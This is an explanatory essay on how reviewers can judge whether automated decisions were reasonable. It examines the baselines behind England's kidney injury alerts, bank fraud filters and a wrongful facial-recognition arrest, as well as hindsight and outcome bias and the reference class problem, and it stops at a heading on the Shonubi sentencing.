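# Judging whether an automated decision was reasonable: finding and checking the baseline behind it

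## What a baseline is and how a decision depends on it

Many decisions made wholly or partly by software are comparisons. A fraud filter compares a payment with the customer's usual spending. Laboratory software compares a blood result with the patient's earlier ones, and a chatbot that handles refunds compares a request with the shop's written policy. The *baseline* is what the software compares each case against. It can be a value, a range, a population, a rule or a fact.

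Someone judging whether such a decision was reasonable will miss problems with the baseline if they check only the arithmetic. The software may have followed its instructions correctly and still produced a worthless result because the comparison made no sense for the case. For example, the customer may have just moved abroad, or the shop may have changed its policy the week before.

*Reference data* are the stored data from which the software reads or computes the baseline, and each item in them is a reference value. The software can read a refund policy directly, but it has to compute "usual spending" from past payments, and somebody had to choose how (as an average or a median, over a month or a year). The *decision rule* sets what happens based on the comparison, for instance that the bank holds any payment above five times the usual amount. The *reviewer* is the person who judges the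 decision, either before or after it takes effect. A language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, can also do this work and is then called a *model judge*.

In a simple decision rule, the software divides the new value *x* by the baseline *b* and acts if the ratio reaches a threshold *t*. In any given case, it therefore acts if the baseline is at most *x*/*t* and does not act if the baseline is higher. Halving the baseline has the same effect as halving the threshold, but the rule gives a figure only for the threshold.

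### The English alert for acute kidney injury

Hospital laboratories across England run an automated decision of this kind, and its rules are public. The decision concerns acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function that the UK Kidney Association (2025) links to about 80,000 hospital deaths a year in the United Kingdom. AKI often causes no symptoms. Doctors usually detect it by measuring creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood and that builds up when the kidneys fail. The normal level differs from person to person, so a rise above the patient's own earlier level is better evidence of AKI than the level itself. The laboratory needs a baseline to measure that rise.

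NHS England (2014) directed hospital trusts with pathology services to build one national detection algorithm into their laboratory software by 9 March 2015. Some hospitals already had their own detection systems, and NHS England explained in answers published with the directive that one hospital's system might identify a patient whom another's would miss. Implementations of the national algorithm could still differ, because software suppliers and laboratories had to turn the specification into working code. Only a central re-run of the rule on the same results can show whether they all did so in the same way.

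The algorithm runs on each new creatinine result. Sawhney, Fluck and colleagues (2015), in *Acute kidney injury*, list its three criteria, any one of which is enough:

- the new result is at least 1.5 times the median of all results from 8 to 365 days ago;
- the new result is at least 1.5 times the lowest result within 7 days;
- the new result is more than 26 micromoles per litre (µmol/L) above the lowest result within 48 hours.

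The size of the rise then determines the stage. Stage 1 is a ratio from 1.5 up to 2, or a rise of more than 26 µmol/L. Stage 2 is a ratio from 2 up to 3. Stage 3 is a ratio of 3 or more or, in adults, a ratio of at least 1.5 with a new result above 354 µmol/L. A patient with no result from the past year has no baseline, so the software can only flag a high value as abnormal.

In the terms above, the patient's stored results are the reference data, the median and the two minimums are the baselines, and the thresholds and the "any one is enough" clause form the decision rule. The UK Renal Registry's *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (2014, revised January 2024) separates detection from alerting, although most writers call both steps together an alert. The software adds a line with the stage to the laboratory report, and each hospital decides how that line reaches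 a doctor.

### One patient, several baselines

A hypothetical patient has a new creatinine of 150 µmol/L. The earlier results, oldest first, are 90, 92, 96, 130 and 138, all more than a week but less than a year old. None is recent enough for the 48-hour or 7-day criteria, so the decision depends on the median of the five, which is 96. The new result is 1.56 times the median, which triggers a stage 1 alert.

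Other summaries of the same five results are just as easy to compute. If the threshold is 1.5 times the baseline, a new result of 150 triggers the alert whenever the baseline is 100 or less.

| Baseline taken from the five results | Value (µmol/L) | Ratio | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90 | 1.67 | yes |
| Median (the national rule) | 96 | 1.56 | yes |
| Mean | 109.2 | 1.37 | no |
| Latest | 138 | 1.09 | no |

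Small differences in the timing of tests also affect whether an alert fires. If the patient had had one more test in the recent period, with a result of 135, the median of the six results would be 113, the ratio would be 1.33, and no alert would fire, although the patient would be no healthier. There would also be no alert if the result of 90 were 366 days old and dropped out of the window, because the median of the remaining four is also 113. The earlier increases did not trigger an alert either. If each test came more than a week after the one before, the result of 130 was 1.41 times its median and the result of 138 was 1.47 times.

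Sawhney and colleagues applied six reference values, including the most recent result and the lowest one, to the 2003 blood tests of 29,729 adults in the Grampian region of Scotland whose kidney function had tested abnormal. Depending on the reference value, between 1,895 and 5,512 of these people counted as having acute kidney injury. The researchers then checked the methods against patients whose hospital discharge records carried a code for the condition. The lowest result of the past 7 days identified 55.9% of them, the lowest of the past 8 to 365 days identified 87.2%, and the national algorithm, with its three criteria combined, identified 91.2%. Hospitals code only some of the cases they treat, so this check can reveal missed cases but provides little information about false alarms. The researchers also suspected that a falsely high median hid an injury in some patients, as happens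 to the invented patient with the extra test.

### How often the long window decides

In Wales, which runs an alert on the same three criteria, the alert depends on results up to a year old more often than not, so it matters how the software treats them. For *Understanding Electronic AKI Alerts* (2017), Holmes, Roberts and colleagues collected every alert for adults in the Welsh health service, which serves about 3 million people, between November 2013 and April 2016. They removed 38,993 of the 146,512 alerts, including those for dialysis patients and some types that earlier work had found unreliable. They then treated all alerts for one patient within 90 days as a single episode and classed it by the criterion behind the first alert. They had follow-up data for 47,090 episodes.

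| Baseline behind the first alert | Share of episodes | Arose in hospital | Died within 90 days | Kidney function not recovered within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result within 48 hours | 9.6% | 79.3% | 28.3% | 7.9% |
| Result within 7 days | 27.3% | 79.9% | 32.4% | 22.4% |
| Median of 8 to 365 days | 63.1% | 18.4% | 26.6% | 16.5% |

The long window accounted for 63.1% of all episodes and 86.3% of those that began outside hospital, probably because few people at home had had a blood test in the previous week. It also accounted for 88.9% of the episodes that were already at stage 3 when the first alert fired. Holmes and colleagues concede that doctors may distrust a baseline many months old, but they argue that an alert without it would miss the most severe cases, and these figures strongly support their argument.

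The differences between the rows need careful interpretation because, as Holmes and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm partly creates the groups it appears to discover. In Wales the 48-hour criterion produces an alert only when the other two are not met, so it picks up rises of more than 26 µmol/L that are still smaller than 50%. Such rises are possible only from a baseline above 52 µmol/L, and a higher baseline leaves more room for them. Patients in the 48-hour row started from a mean of 128 µmol/L, and 65% of them already had chronic kidney disease, a long-standing loss of function. All of their alerts were stage 1, as the order of the criteria guarantees. Holmes and colleagues suspect that mortality was higher in the 7-day row because doctors test their sickest patients more often.

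High mortality among these patients does not show that the baselines were sound, either. *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury on healthcare*, an October 2025 preprint by Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, compared Welsh patients just above the 50% threshold with patients just below it. They reasoned that creatinine measurements vary enough at random that patients with rises of 49% and 51% are similar. About 30% of hospital patients just below the threshold died within a year, and the researchers found no significant effect of the alert on deaths or admissions. People whose creatinine has risen by nearly half are often very ill, with or without an alert. For the invented patient, the threshold is 144 µmol/L, so a result of 143 would not have triggered an alert.

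A baseline drawn from the whole population would have flagged different patients. Welsh laboratories treat creatinine of 58 to 110 µmol/L as normal for men and 46 to 92 for women. Holmes and colleagues found that in 19.2% of episodes, the creatinine that triggered the alert was still within the normal range, and 22.6% of these patients died within 90 days. Checking only against the normal range would have missed all of them. It would also have marked the invented patient as abnormal two tests earlier, at 130 µmol/L.

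### The two dates of a reference value

Every reference value has a *validity period*, the time during which it was true or in force, and a *recording date*, the day the system received it. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period on 1 March but doesn't upload the new text until 10 March. A chatbot that grants a refund on 5 March under the old text has applied an outdated policy, but it was the only one the chatbot had. A reviewer in April who sees only the current text, without either date, will probably conclude that the chatbot misread it.

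A blood test result is valid from the time a nurse draws the sample, but the laboratory receives the sample later. The UK Renal Registry tells laboratories to find out which of the two times their software uses, because the shortest window is measured in hours. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 100 µmol/L in a sample drawn at 9:00 on Monday and 130 in one drawn at 8:00 on Wednesday. The rise of 30 µmol/L over 47 hours meets the 48-hour criterion. If the laboratory received the samples at 9:30 on Monday and 11:00 on Wednesday, and the software counts from receipt, the gap is 49 and a half hours and the criterion is not met. The registry also warns that some systems fill in midnight when nobody recorded a time. If that happened to the collection time of Monday's sample, the gap between collection times would be 56 hours.

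The end of a validity period is harder to determine than its start. A policy has a last day, but a creatinine result is true only of the moment when the nurse drew the blood, and how long it continues to describe the patient depends on what happens to them. By convention, the national algorithm counts every result from 8 to 365 days old equally towards the median and excludes older ones. The invented patient's 96 and later 138 therefore carry the same weight.

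### Three places where a baseline enters

So far, "baseline" has meant the data the software compared the case with. A reviewer who asks whether the decision was reasonable introduces two more baselines.

One is the standard of conduct, the rule or practice by which the reviewer judges what the decision-maker did. For the laboratory, this is the national specification. NHS England issued the directive on 9 June 2014 and gave trusts until 9 March 2015 to comply, so a hospital still using its own detection rule in autumn 2014 was within the deadline. Other standards apply to doctors and laboratory staff. Under draft guidelines from the Royal College of Pathologists, which the UK Renal Registry reprints, a laboratory passes on a hospital patient's new stage 1 or stage 2 result within two hours, usually by telephone. An alert can therefore meet the national specification and still reach the ward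 too late.

The other is the answer that the reviewer believes to be right. Sawhney, Marks and colleagues (2015), in *Maximising Acute Kidney Injury Alerts*, compared the national algorithm with the diagnoses that kidney specialists had made from the full case notes of 4,464 patients in Grampian. The algorithm alerted for 90.5% of the patients in whom the specialists had diagnosed acute kidney injury by an older definition. It also alerted for 14.0% of those they had classed as having chronic disease only, who made up about one in five of all the patients it picked out. The specialists had used a different baseline, so these were not necessarily false alarms. They looked back six months for an earlier result, while the algorithm looks back a year. If they found none, they accepted a fall in creatinine during the following six months as evidence that the earlier level had been lower. A laboratory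 does not have those later results when it issues an alert. Even with them, the specialists left 1,305 patients unclassified.

The alert for the invented patient was correct under the national specification, since 1.56 exceeds 1.5. A doctor who sees 138 as the patient's current level will say that almost nothing has changed since the last test, and that a slow decline over months is chronic disease. Another doctor may take 96 as the last healthy value and read 130 and 138 as the first signs of an injury that fell just short of triggering an alert on the earlier tests. The five numbers fit both accounts. It would help to know whether the 138 is nine days old or four months old.

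Whether the alert was reasonable also depends on what it is for. In *Applications for detection of acute kidney injury using electronic medical records*, a consensus conference of specialists recommended that doctors treat such an alert as a reason to examine the patient sooner, not as a diagnosis. This alert is easy to defend as a reason to examine someone whose creatinine has risen from 90 to 150 within a year. It may be false as a diagnosis, and next month's blood tests may show this, but the laboratory did not have those results when the alert fired.

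## The difference between a reasonable decision and a correct one

A decision is *correct* if it matches the facts, whether or not the decision-maker could have known them. It is *reasonable* if it was justified by the information the decision-maker had or should have obtained at the time. A kidney alert can therefore be reasonable and still turn out to be a false alarm. Reviewers often learn how a case ended before they look at how the decision was made, which makes it hard to judge whether the decision was reasonable separately from whether it was correct.

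### Four bodies of information

A reviewer can judge a decision against the information the system had when it decided, the information it could have obtained with reasonable effort, what was true at the time, or what the reviewer knows now. The verdict can depend on which of these the reviewer uses.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter holds any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. In May a customer moves from Leeds to Lisbon and gives the bank her new address, but the filter keeps comparing her payments with last year's. In June a thief uses her card in a Lisbon shop. The filter calculates a 12% chance of fraud based on her spending in Leeds, so it holds the payment. Based on her spending since the move, it would have calculated a 4% chance. When the bank asks about the payment in the autumn, the customer mistakes it for one of her own, and the bank records it as genuine.

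| Body of information | Content in this case | Was it right to hold the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter held | Spending in Leeds; 12% chance of fraud | yes |
| What it could have obtained | Spending since the move; 4% chance of fraud | no |
| What was true then | A thief was using the card | yes |
| What the reviewer knows now | The customer says the payment was hers | no |

The decision was correct because it stopped a thief, but it was not reasonable if the filter could easily have looked up the new address. A reviewer who opens the file in the autumn will see the outdated baseline beside the customer's statement and will probably mistake the decision for a false alarm caused by that baseline.

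What happened in June doesn't change, but the reviewer knows it only through evidence, which can be incomplete or wrong. Some of that evidence comes from later events that nobody could have looked up in June, such as the same thief's attempts on other cards.

Whether a system held a piece of information or only could have obtained it depends on whose decision is under review. The bank had the new address, but its fraud filter did not. A reviewer judging the bank should count the address as information the decision-maker held, while one judging the filter has to ask whether its designers should have connected it to the address records.

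### How probable is probable enough

The 10% threshold comes from the costs of the two possible errors. Call the cost of a false alarm *C_fp* and the cost of a miss *C_fn*, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of fraud is *p*, holding the payment costs (1 − *p*) × *C_fp* on average, and releasing it costs *p* × *C_fn*. Holding is cheaper when

*p* > *C_fp* / (*C_fp* + *C_fn*).

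If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 0.10. At a probability of 0.12, holding the payment costs 0.88 on average and releasing it costs 1.08, so the bank should hold it. At 0.04, holding costs 0.96 and releasing costs 0.36, so the bank should release it. The costs and the rule are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because the baseline does.

When the threshold is low, most reasonable decisions to act are incorrect. If the bank holds 100 payments that each have a 12% chance of being fraudulent, it will stop about 12 thefts and inconvenience about 88 honest customers. A reviewer who checks the files one at a time will count 88 mistakes, but those mistakes cost 88 units in total, while releasing all 100 payments would have cost 108.

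The weight given to the harm from each kind of error needs checking as carefully as the probability. A bank may give little weight to a held payment, while a customer stranded at a petrol station would give it much more. If a false alarm has a weight of 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.18, and a 12% chance no longer justifies holding the payment. Similarly, a kidney alert can justify an early examination at a lower probability than it can justify treatment, because an unnecessary examination does little harm.

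This rule is a simple case of subjective expected utility theory, which tells a decision-maker to assign probabilities and values to the possible consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, uses the theory as one possible standard for judging AI systems in insurance, where it may take years to learn how a claim turned out. He distinguishes whether a system's choices match known outcomes or expert labels from whether the system combines probabilities and values as a stated standard requires. A reviewer can investigate the second without knowing any outcomes, for instance by raising the stated cost of a miss and checking whether the filter then holds more payments. The bank's filter would pass such a test even though its 12% was wrong, because it combined that figure with the costs as the rule requires.

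### When the decision-maker should have checked

Almost any mistake looks like a failure to check, because some further enquiry would nearly always have revealed it. The duty to check therefore needs a limit. A decision-maker should refresh a baseline when the chance that it has changed, multiplied by the loss if it has, exceeds the cost of checking:

*q* × *L* > *K*.

In the bank's case, the loss *L* is the extra cost of holding a payment that the current baseline would have let through, which is 0.96 minus 0.36, or 0.60. If one unit is worth £10, that is £6. Suppose 5% of customers have changed their spending habits enough to matter. Checking then saves an average of 30 pence per payment. That justifies an automatic look-up in the address records, which costs perhaps a penny, but not a telephone call, which costs perhaps £4. If three payments in a row come from Lisbon, the chance that the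 baseline has changed may rise to 80%. The expected saving is then £4.80, so the call is worth making if the look-up is not available.

A check has no value for a decision that it cannot change. If the old baseline gave a 50% chance of fraud and the current one gave 30%, the bank would hold the payment in either case, so *L* would be zero. But one check can inform many decisions. If a chatbot answers a thousand refund requests a day from one policy text, checking that text would be wasteful for a single request but may be required for the whole day's requests, because the effort is spread over all of them.

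The reviewer must also use the value of *q* that was justified at the time of the decision. Someone who knows that the customer had moved will be tempted to set it at 100%. The expected saving then becomes the full £6, and it looks as if the bank should have made the £4 telephone call to everyone.

### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

On 29 January 2023, a man in Detroit reported that a robber had taken his car at gunpoint, apparently with the help of a woman the man had spent part of the day with. Eighteen days later the police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and had nothing to do with the crime. Woodruff sued LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the investigation. Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out these facts in the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which ended the lawsuit.

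Oliver had security footage of the woman returning the victim's phone to a petrol station, and she asked the department's intelligence unit to run a facial recognition search on it. This software measures the face in an image and ranks stored photographs by their similarity to it. The search produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, and two colleagues confirmed his choice. The next day a detective put a 2015 police photograph of her, rather than the picture the search had found, in a line-up of six, and the victim picked her out. Oliver requested an arrest warrant the following day.

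When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that the police had the wrong person. The woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant, and Oliver had seen no tattoo on that woman's right arm, where Woodruff has a large rose.

Neither side disputed that the photograph was eight years old. Levy made no finding on whether the detective could have used a newer one. But the team that arrested Woodruff had received a file with her Facebook business page and additional photographs, so the police were able to find other pictures of her within two weeks of the line-up.

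The age of the photograph may not have caused the error, however. Woodruff was about 31 weeks pregnant on the day of the robbery, and even a picture taken a year earlier would not have shown that. The facial recognition search had also led the investigator to her through a different photograph. The surest way for the police to learn what she looked like in January 2023 was to see her in person.

The four bodies of information in this case were as follows. Oliver held the victim's identification and Woodruff's criminal record, which mentioned a tattoo on the upper right arm. There was no indication that Oliver knew how old the photograph was, though the detective who chose it may have known. Woodruff's lawyer argued that Oliver could have obtained enough information by driving fifteen minutes to the house. Another possible source was a man the police had caught driving the stolen car, who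 recognised the woman in a picture as a Facebook friend called Trinidad. The facts at the time and everything that has come out since both show that Woodruff was innocent.

The test for a duty to check supports the visit even on assumptions generous to the police. Driving there and back and waiting an hour for Woodruff to appear would have taken an hour and a half. She spent about ten hours in jail, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2025). If an hour of police time counts the same as an hour in a cell, and all other harms are ignored, the visit was worth making as long as the chance of a mistaken identification was above 15%. It is hard to argue that the chance was lower, given a blurred image of a woman in a hat, 73 candidates and an unexplained tattoo. Delay can put people at risk when a suspect may be dangerous, but twelve days passed between the warrant request and the arrest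 anyway.

The victim's choice in the line-up was influenced by the software's match, so it was not a second, independent piece of evidence. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), a submission to the court from a civil liberties organisation that was not a party to the case, explains why. The software had selected Woodruff because she resembled the woman in the footage, and the police then placed her among five people chosen by hand, who would resemble that woman less. A witness could therefore be expected to choose Woodruff whether or not she was guilty.

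Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the police think there is a 50% chance that they have the right woman. A witness would pick the right woman out of a line-up 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance to 89%. If the innocent person is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 57%.

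Whether a decision is reasonable can also change during a case. By the afternoon of the arrest, Oliver knew that Woodruff was innocent and had told her superior and the magistrate. Woodruff was still held until seven that evening because Oliver believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. The charges remained in place for another 19 days. Even if the warrant request of 4 February was reasonable, there was no longer a good reason to detain Woodruff that afternoon, and the people with the power to end her detention did not act on what Oliver had found out.

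### What the law lets a reviewer consider

Levy described the arrest and detention as troubling, but she ruled for Oliver. A court deciding whether a warrant had enough support looks only at the officer's written statement (the "four corners of the affidavit"). That excluded the drive that Oliver did not make. A court also considers facts that the officer left out, but only if she omitted them deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and they were necessary to the case for an arrest. Levy found no sign that Oliver knew how old the photograph was. She accepted that leaving out the tattoo may have been negligent, but negligence was not enough. Woodruff's lawyer had cited no applicable law requiring an officer to investigate further when she was unaware of evidence pointing to innocence.

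These rules limit the reviewer almost entirely to the information the officer had. A full judgment of reasonableness must also consider what she could have obtained, which the rules mostly leave out. The ruling therefore establishes only that Oliver was not liable on the arguments put to the court, not that the police acted reasonably. Levy also did not decide whether the facial recognition search had tainted the line-up, because Woodruff's side chose not to adopt the ACLU's argument. Michigan Public reported plans for an appeal.

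Levy added that even if she had accepted that argument, qualified immunity would probably have protected Oliver, since no earlier case had given Oliver fair warning. This doctrine shields officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established when they acted. Officials are therefore judged by the standard of conduct at the time, as well as the facts at the time. Detroit has since forbidden its officers to seek a warrant based on a facial recognition lead and a line-up without further independent and reliable evidence. That amounts to a written duty to check, but a reviewer cannot hold Oliver to a rule that the department adopted later.

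The best-known American statement against hindsight comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case about police who used force on a diabetic man they wrongly suspected of a crime. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess the use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with hindsight. Similarly, when American courts review a government agency's decision, they normally consider only the record the agency had before it, so neither side can rely on evidence gathered afterwards. A court can still set the decision aside if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, which leaves more room for a duty to check than a rule limiting review to the text of an affidavit.

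### Reviewers who know the outcome

Legal rules can keep later evidence out of a courtroom, but most reviewers of automated decisions already know what happened. This knowledge distorts their judgment in two ways that psychologists distinguish. *Hindsight bias* changes how probable the outcome seems to have been, while *outcome bias* changes how good the decision seems, even when the reviewer knows exactly how probable the outcome was.

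Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people descriptions of events and asked them to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Some knew the real outcome and had to answer as people who didn't know it would. They gave that outcome a higher probability than the uninformed people actually did. In the bank's case, a reviewer who learns that a released payment was fraudulent may believe the risk looked like 15% at the time, when the then-current baseline gave 4%. Since 15% is above the threshold, the reviewer will blame the bank for a reasonable decision.

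In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) set out to isolate outcome bias by telling participants everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. They called this shared knowledge *joint information*. The decision-maker had no *actor information*, meaning relevant knowledge that the participants lacked. The participants' only *judge information*, meaning knowledge that the decision-maker lacked, was the outcome.

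In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case involved a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. When his doctor chose to operate and he survived, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85. When he died, they gave the same decision an average of −0.05. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven also showed this bias toward good outcomes.

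People reading a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description revealed. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles, in which nothing could be hidden. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

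In their last experiment, the worse decision could have the better outcome. A student chose twice between an ordinary pack of cards and a pack with an unknown mixture of red and black, and a red card won money. In one version, the student chose the unknown pack first and then switched. Switching was a poor choice if the first card was red, because that suggested the pack contained many reds, but it made sense if the first card was black. Participants nonetheless became more willing to let the student choose for them after two wins (13 more willing, 1 less) and less willing after two losses (3 more, 12 less), although the student who lost had made the better decision.

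These samples were small, and in the first experiment every student rated both versions of each case, and some remembered their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the doctor made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient decided for himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. The differences amount to 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, large effects for a psychological experiment. Even after a death, the average rating was slightly positive, so participants still approved of the decision on average, but less strongly. The experiment had no version without an outcome, so it cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

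The replication differs from the original on what people believe they ought to do. Asked whether one should take the outcome into account, participants gave average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Most of them were therefore following their own standard, even if decision theorists reject it. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count. Among them the difference was 0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08. The direction agrees with the 1988 result, but the size of the effect in this group remains uncertain.

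People also use outcomes to judge automated advice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 adults identify pictures they had seen before, with help from a decision aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and rated their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, their trust fell further if their final answer was also wrong. The recommendation was equally wrong in either case, so a system whose users catch its mistakes may seem more reliable than it is.

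A record of the probability the system calculated at the time should limit hindsight bias, because the reviewer does not have to depend on memory. It cannot be relied on to remove outcome bias, which participants in the heart case showed even with the 8% figure in front of them. Withholding the outcome until the reviewer has written down a verdict would address both biases, but this is possible only if someone else prepares the file and the outcome is not already public.

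### When a bad outcome is evidence

One objection is that reviewers are often right to pay attention to outcomes, because they seldom have the full file and careless decisions end badly more often than careful ones. Baron and Hershey agree, writing that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect bad decisions. They consider outcomes especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead reviewers about what they knew.

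Suppose a bank releases 100 payments, 20 of them carelessly. If fraud follows 15% of the careless releases and 4% of the careful ones, we would expect 3 frauds among the careless releases and 3.2 among the careful ones. A reviewer who knows only that a release ended in fraud should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it was careless from 20% to 48%. That increase justifies opening the file, but not blaming anyone before reading it.

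Once a reviewer can read the record of a decision, the outcome loses most of its value as evidence about whether the decision was reasonable. If the record shows that the bank used a current baseline, calculated a 4% chance of fraud and released the payment, then a fraud that followed was one of the 4 in 100 that the bank should have expected. The reviewer learns nothing more from it about what the bank knew. This depends on the record being complete and accurate. A reviewer with reason to doubt the record may still give the outcome some weight, but a bad outcome alone is not a reason to doubt it. For an automated decision, the reviewer can check the record to some extent if the system logged which baseline it used.

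Selecting cases by outcome also hides careless decisions that ended well. In the example, a reviewer who opens only the files that ended in fraud will miss 17 of the 20 careless releases, because nothing went wrong in those 17. Luck can also affect the labels in the data used to test a system. Helzner describes a system that ignores signs of trouble in an insurance claim and sends it for routine handling. If the claim stays cheap, someone may label the decision correct. Reviewers can reduce both problems by drawing a random sample of decisions that ended well and judging them on the same information.

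Over many similar decisions, outcomes become strong evidence, but mainly about the baseline. If the chance of fraud is 4%, about 4 in every 100 released payments will be fraudulent. If frauds occur independently of one another, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 100 would contain 12 or more by chance. A bank that sees 12 should conclude that its 4% is probably wrong, and from then on it has a stronger duty to check the baseline because the baseline is more likely to have changed. The early releases in the batch may still have been reasonable, since the bank made them before the frauds were discovered.

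## Choosing the right comparison for the case and for the decision-maker

A bank that finds its 4% estimate is wrong must decide whose payments to count when it computes a new one. It could count payments by all its customers, by customers who have moved abroad, or only by people who recently moved from Leeds to Lisbon. An *appropriate baseline* uses the right group, unit and period for the case, so fresh data from the wrong group will not provide one. A reviewer who judges the software as a decision-maker faces a similar choice, because the standard "at least as careful as a human" means little unless the reviewer specifies which human.

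### One person, many groups

A *reference class* is a group of cases used to judge a single case by how often an outcome occurs in the group. Every case belongs to many such groups, and the frequencies usually differ between them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem and have discussed it since John Venn wrote about it in 1866.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) state the reference class problem precisely in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. With enough data, an insurer can estimate Pr(*F* | *S*), the share of people in a group *S* with a feature *F*, such as dying within the next year. No finite amount of data gives the insurer Pr(*F* | *e*), the probability for one person *e*. The problem arises when *e* belongs to two groups with different shares and neither group lies inside the other. If the insurer looks only for people identical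 to *e* in every respect, it will find none.

A puzzle, in a version by the philosopher Renée Bolinger, illustrates how the choice of comparison group changes the probability. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid. Ten attendees are former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout in the crowd. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we count him as an attendee, 10% as a former Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

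These numbers settle whether Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be in both groups. That can only be Alfred, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, the question would remain open. It is therefore worth checking what overlapping figures imply together before concluding that they conflict.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem arise for other interpretations of probability as well as for the frequency interpretation. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also maintains that the problem remains if we call the probability a degree of belief, because someone still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief. Hájek's answer is that every probability is relative to a condition. Alfred has one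 chance of having cheated given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and the two do not contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which of them anyone should act on. His answer does suggest that a record should state the condition along with the probability, as in "12% among payments made more than 1,000 km from the customer's registered address", because a reviewer cannot check "12%" alone.

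Sometimes one reference class is clearly worse than another that was just as easy to use. Roth and Tolbert recall an evening at the Cosmos Club in Washington, when a white woman presented her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin, who was Black, was a member. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few members were, so the frequencies might have supported a guess based on race alone. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. She could have seen this without any effort, so even the weakest duty to check would have required her to notice it.

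### Narrow groups and broad groups

A narrow group resembles the case more closely but contains fewer people, so its frequency is less reliable. Suppose that 4% of payments like those of the customer in Lisbon are fraudulent, but the bank doesn't know this and has three groups to choose from. If a group's own rate is *r* and it contains *n* payments, the bank's estimate will typically miss *r* by √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) through chance alone. Including the gap between *r* and 4%, the typical total error is √((*r* − 0.04)² + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

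| Group | Payments | True rate in the group | Gap from 4% (points) | Chance error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments made abroad | 1,000,000 | 12% | 8.0 | 0.03 | 8.0 |
| Customers who have moved abroad | 400 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Customers who moved from Leeds to Lisbon this year | 25 | 4% | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The middle group gives the best estimate, although it doesn't fit the customer exactly. With only 25 payments, the bank has a 36% chance of finding no fraud and estimating the risk at zero, and an 8% chance of finding three or more cases, which would put the estimate above its 10% threshold for holding a payment. The million payments give a very precise estimate, but of the wrong risk, and a reviewer who sees only the sample sizes will prefer them.

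The bank can calculate the chance error but not the gap, because it does not know the 4%. The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggests in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* that courts borrow from model selection, the branch of statistics that deals with how finely to divide data. A common criterion, devised by Hirotugu Akaike, justifies an extra group only if it raises the logarithm of the probability of the observed data under the model by more than 1. Suppose 20 of 200 borrowers defaulted, and a lender is considering splitting them into two groups of 100. If one group has 14 defaults and the other has 6, the logarithm rises by 1.8 and the lender should split them, but if the defaults divide 12 to 8, it rises by only 0.4 and the lender should keep one group.

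This is a sensible way to limit manipulation, since neither side in a dispute can simply choose the group that suits it. But any division that improves prediction meets the criterion. At the Cosmos Club, a division by race would have met it if nobody had recorded the uniforms. The criterion does not determine whether it is acceptable to judge someone by a group they belong to.

Narrowing the comparison group to one person doesn't solve the problem of choosing the right group. Kotsoglou argues in *The specific evidence rule* that a class with a single member is a contradiction, because a class is useful only for what its members have in common. A fraud filter that compares a customer with her own past payments still uses a reference class, which is those payments, and they too can come from the wrong place or time.

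### The sentencing of Charles Shonubi

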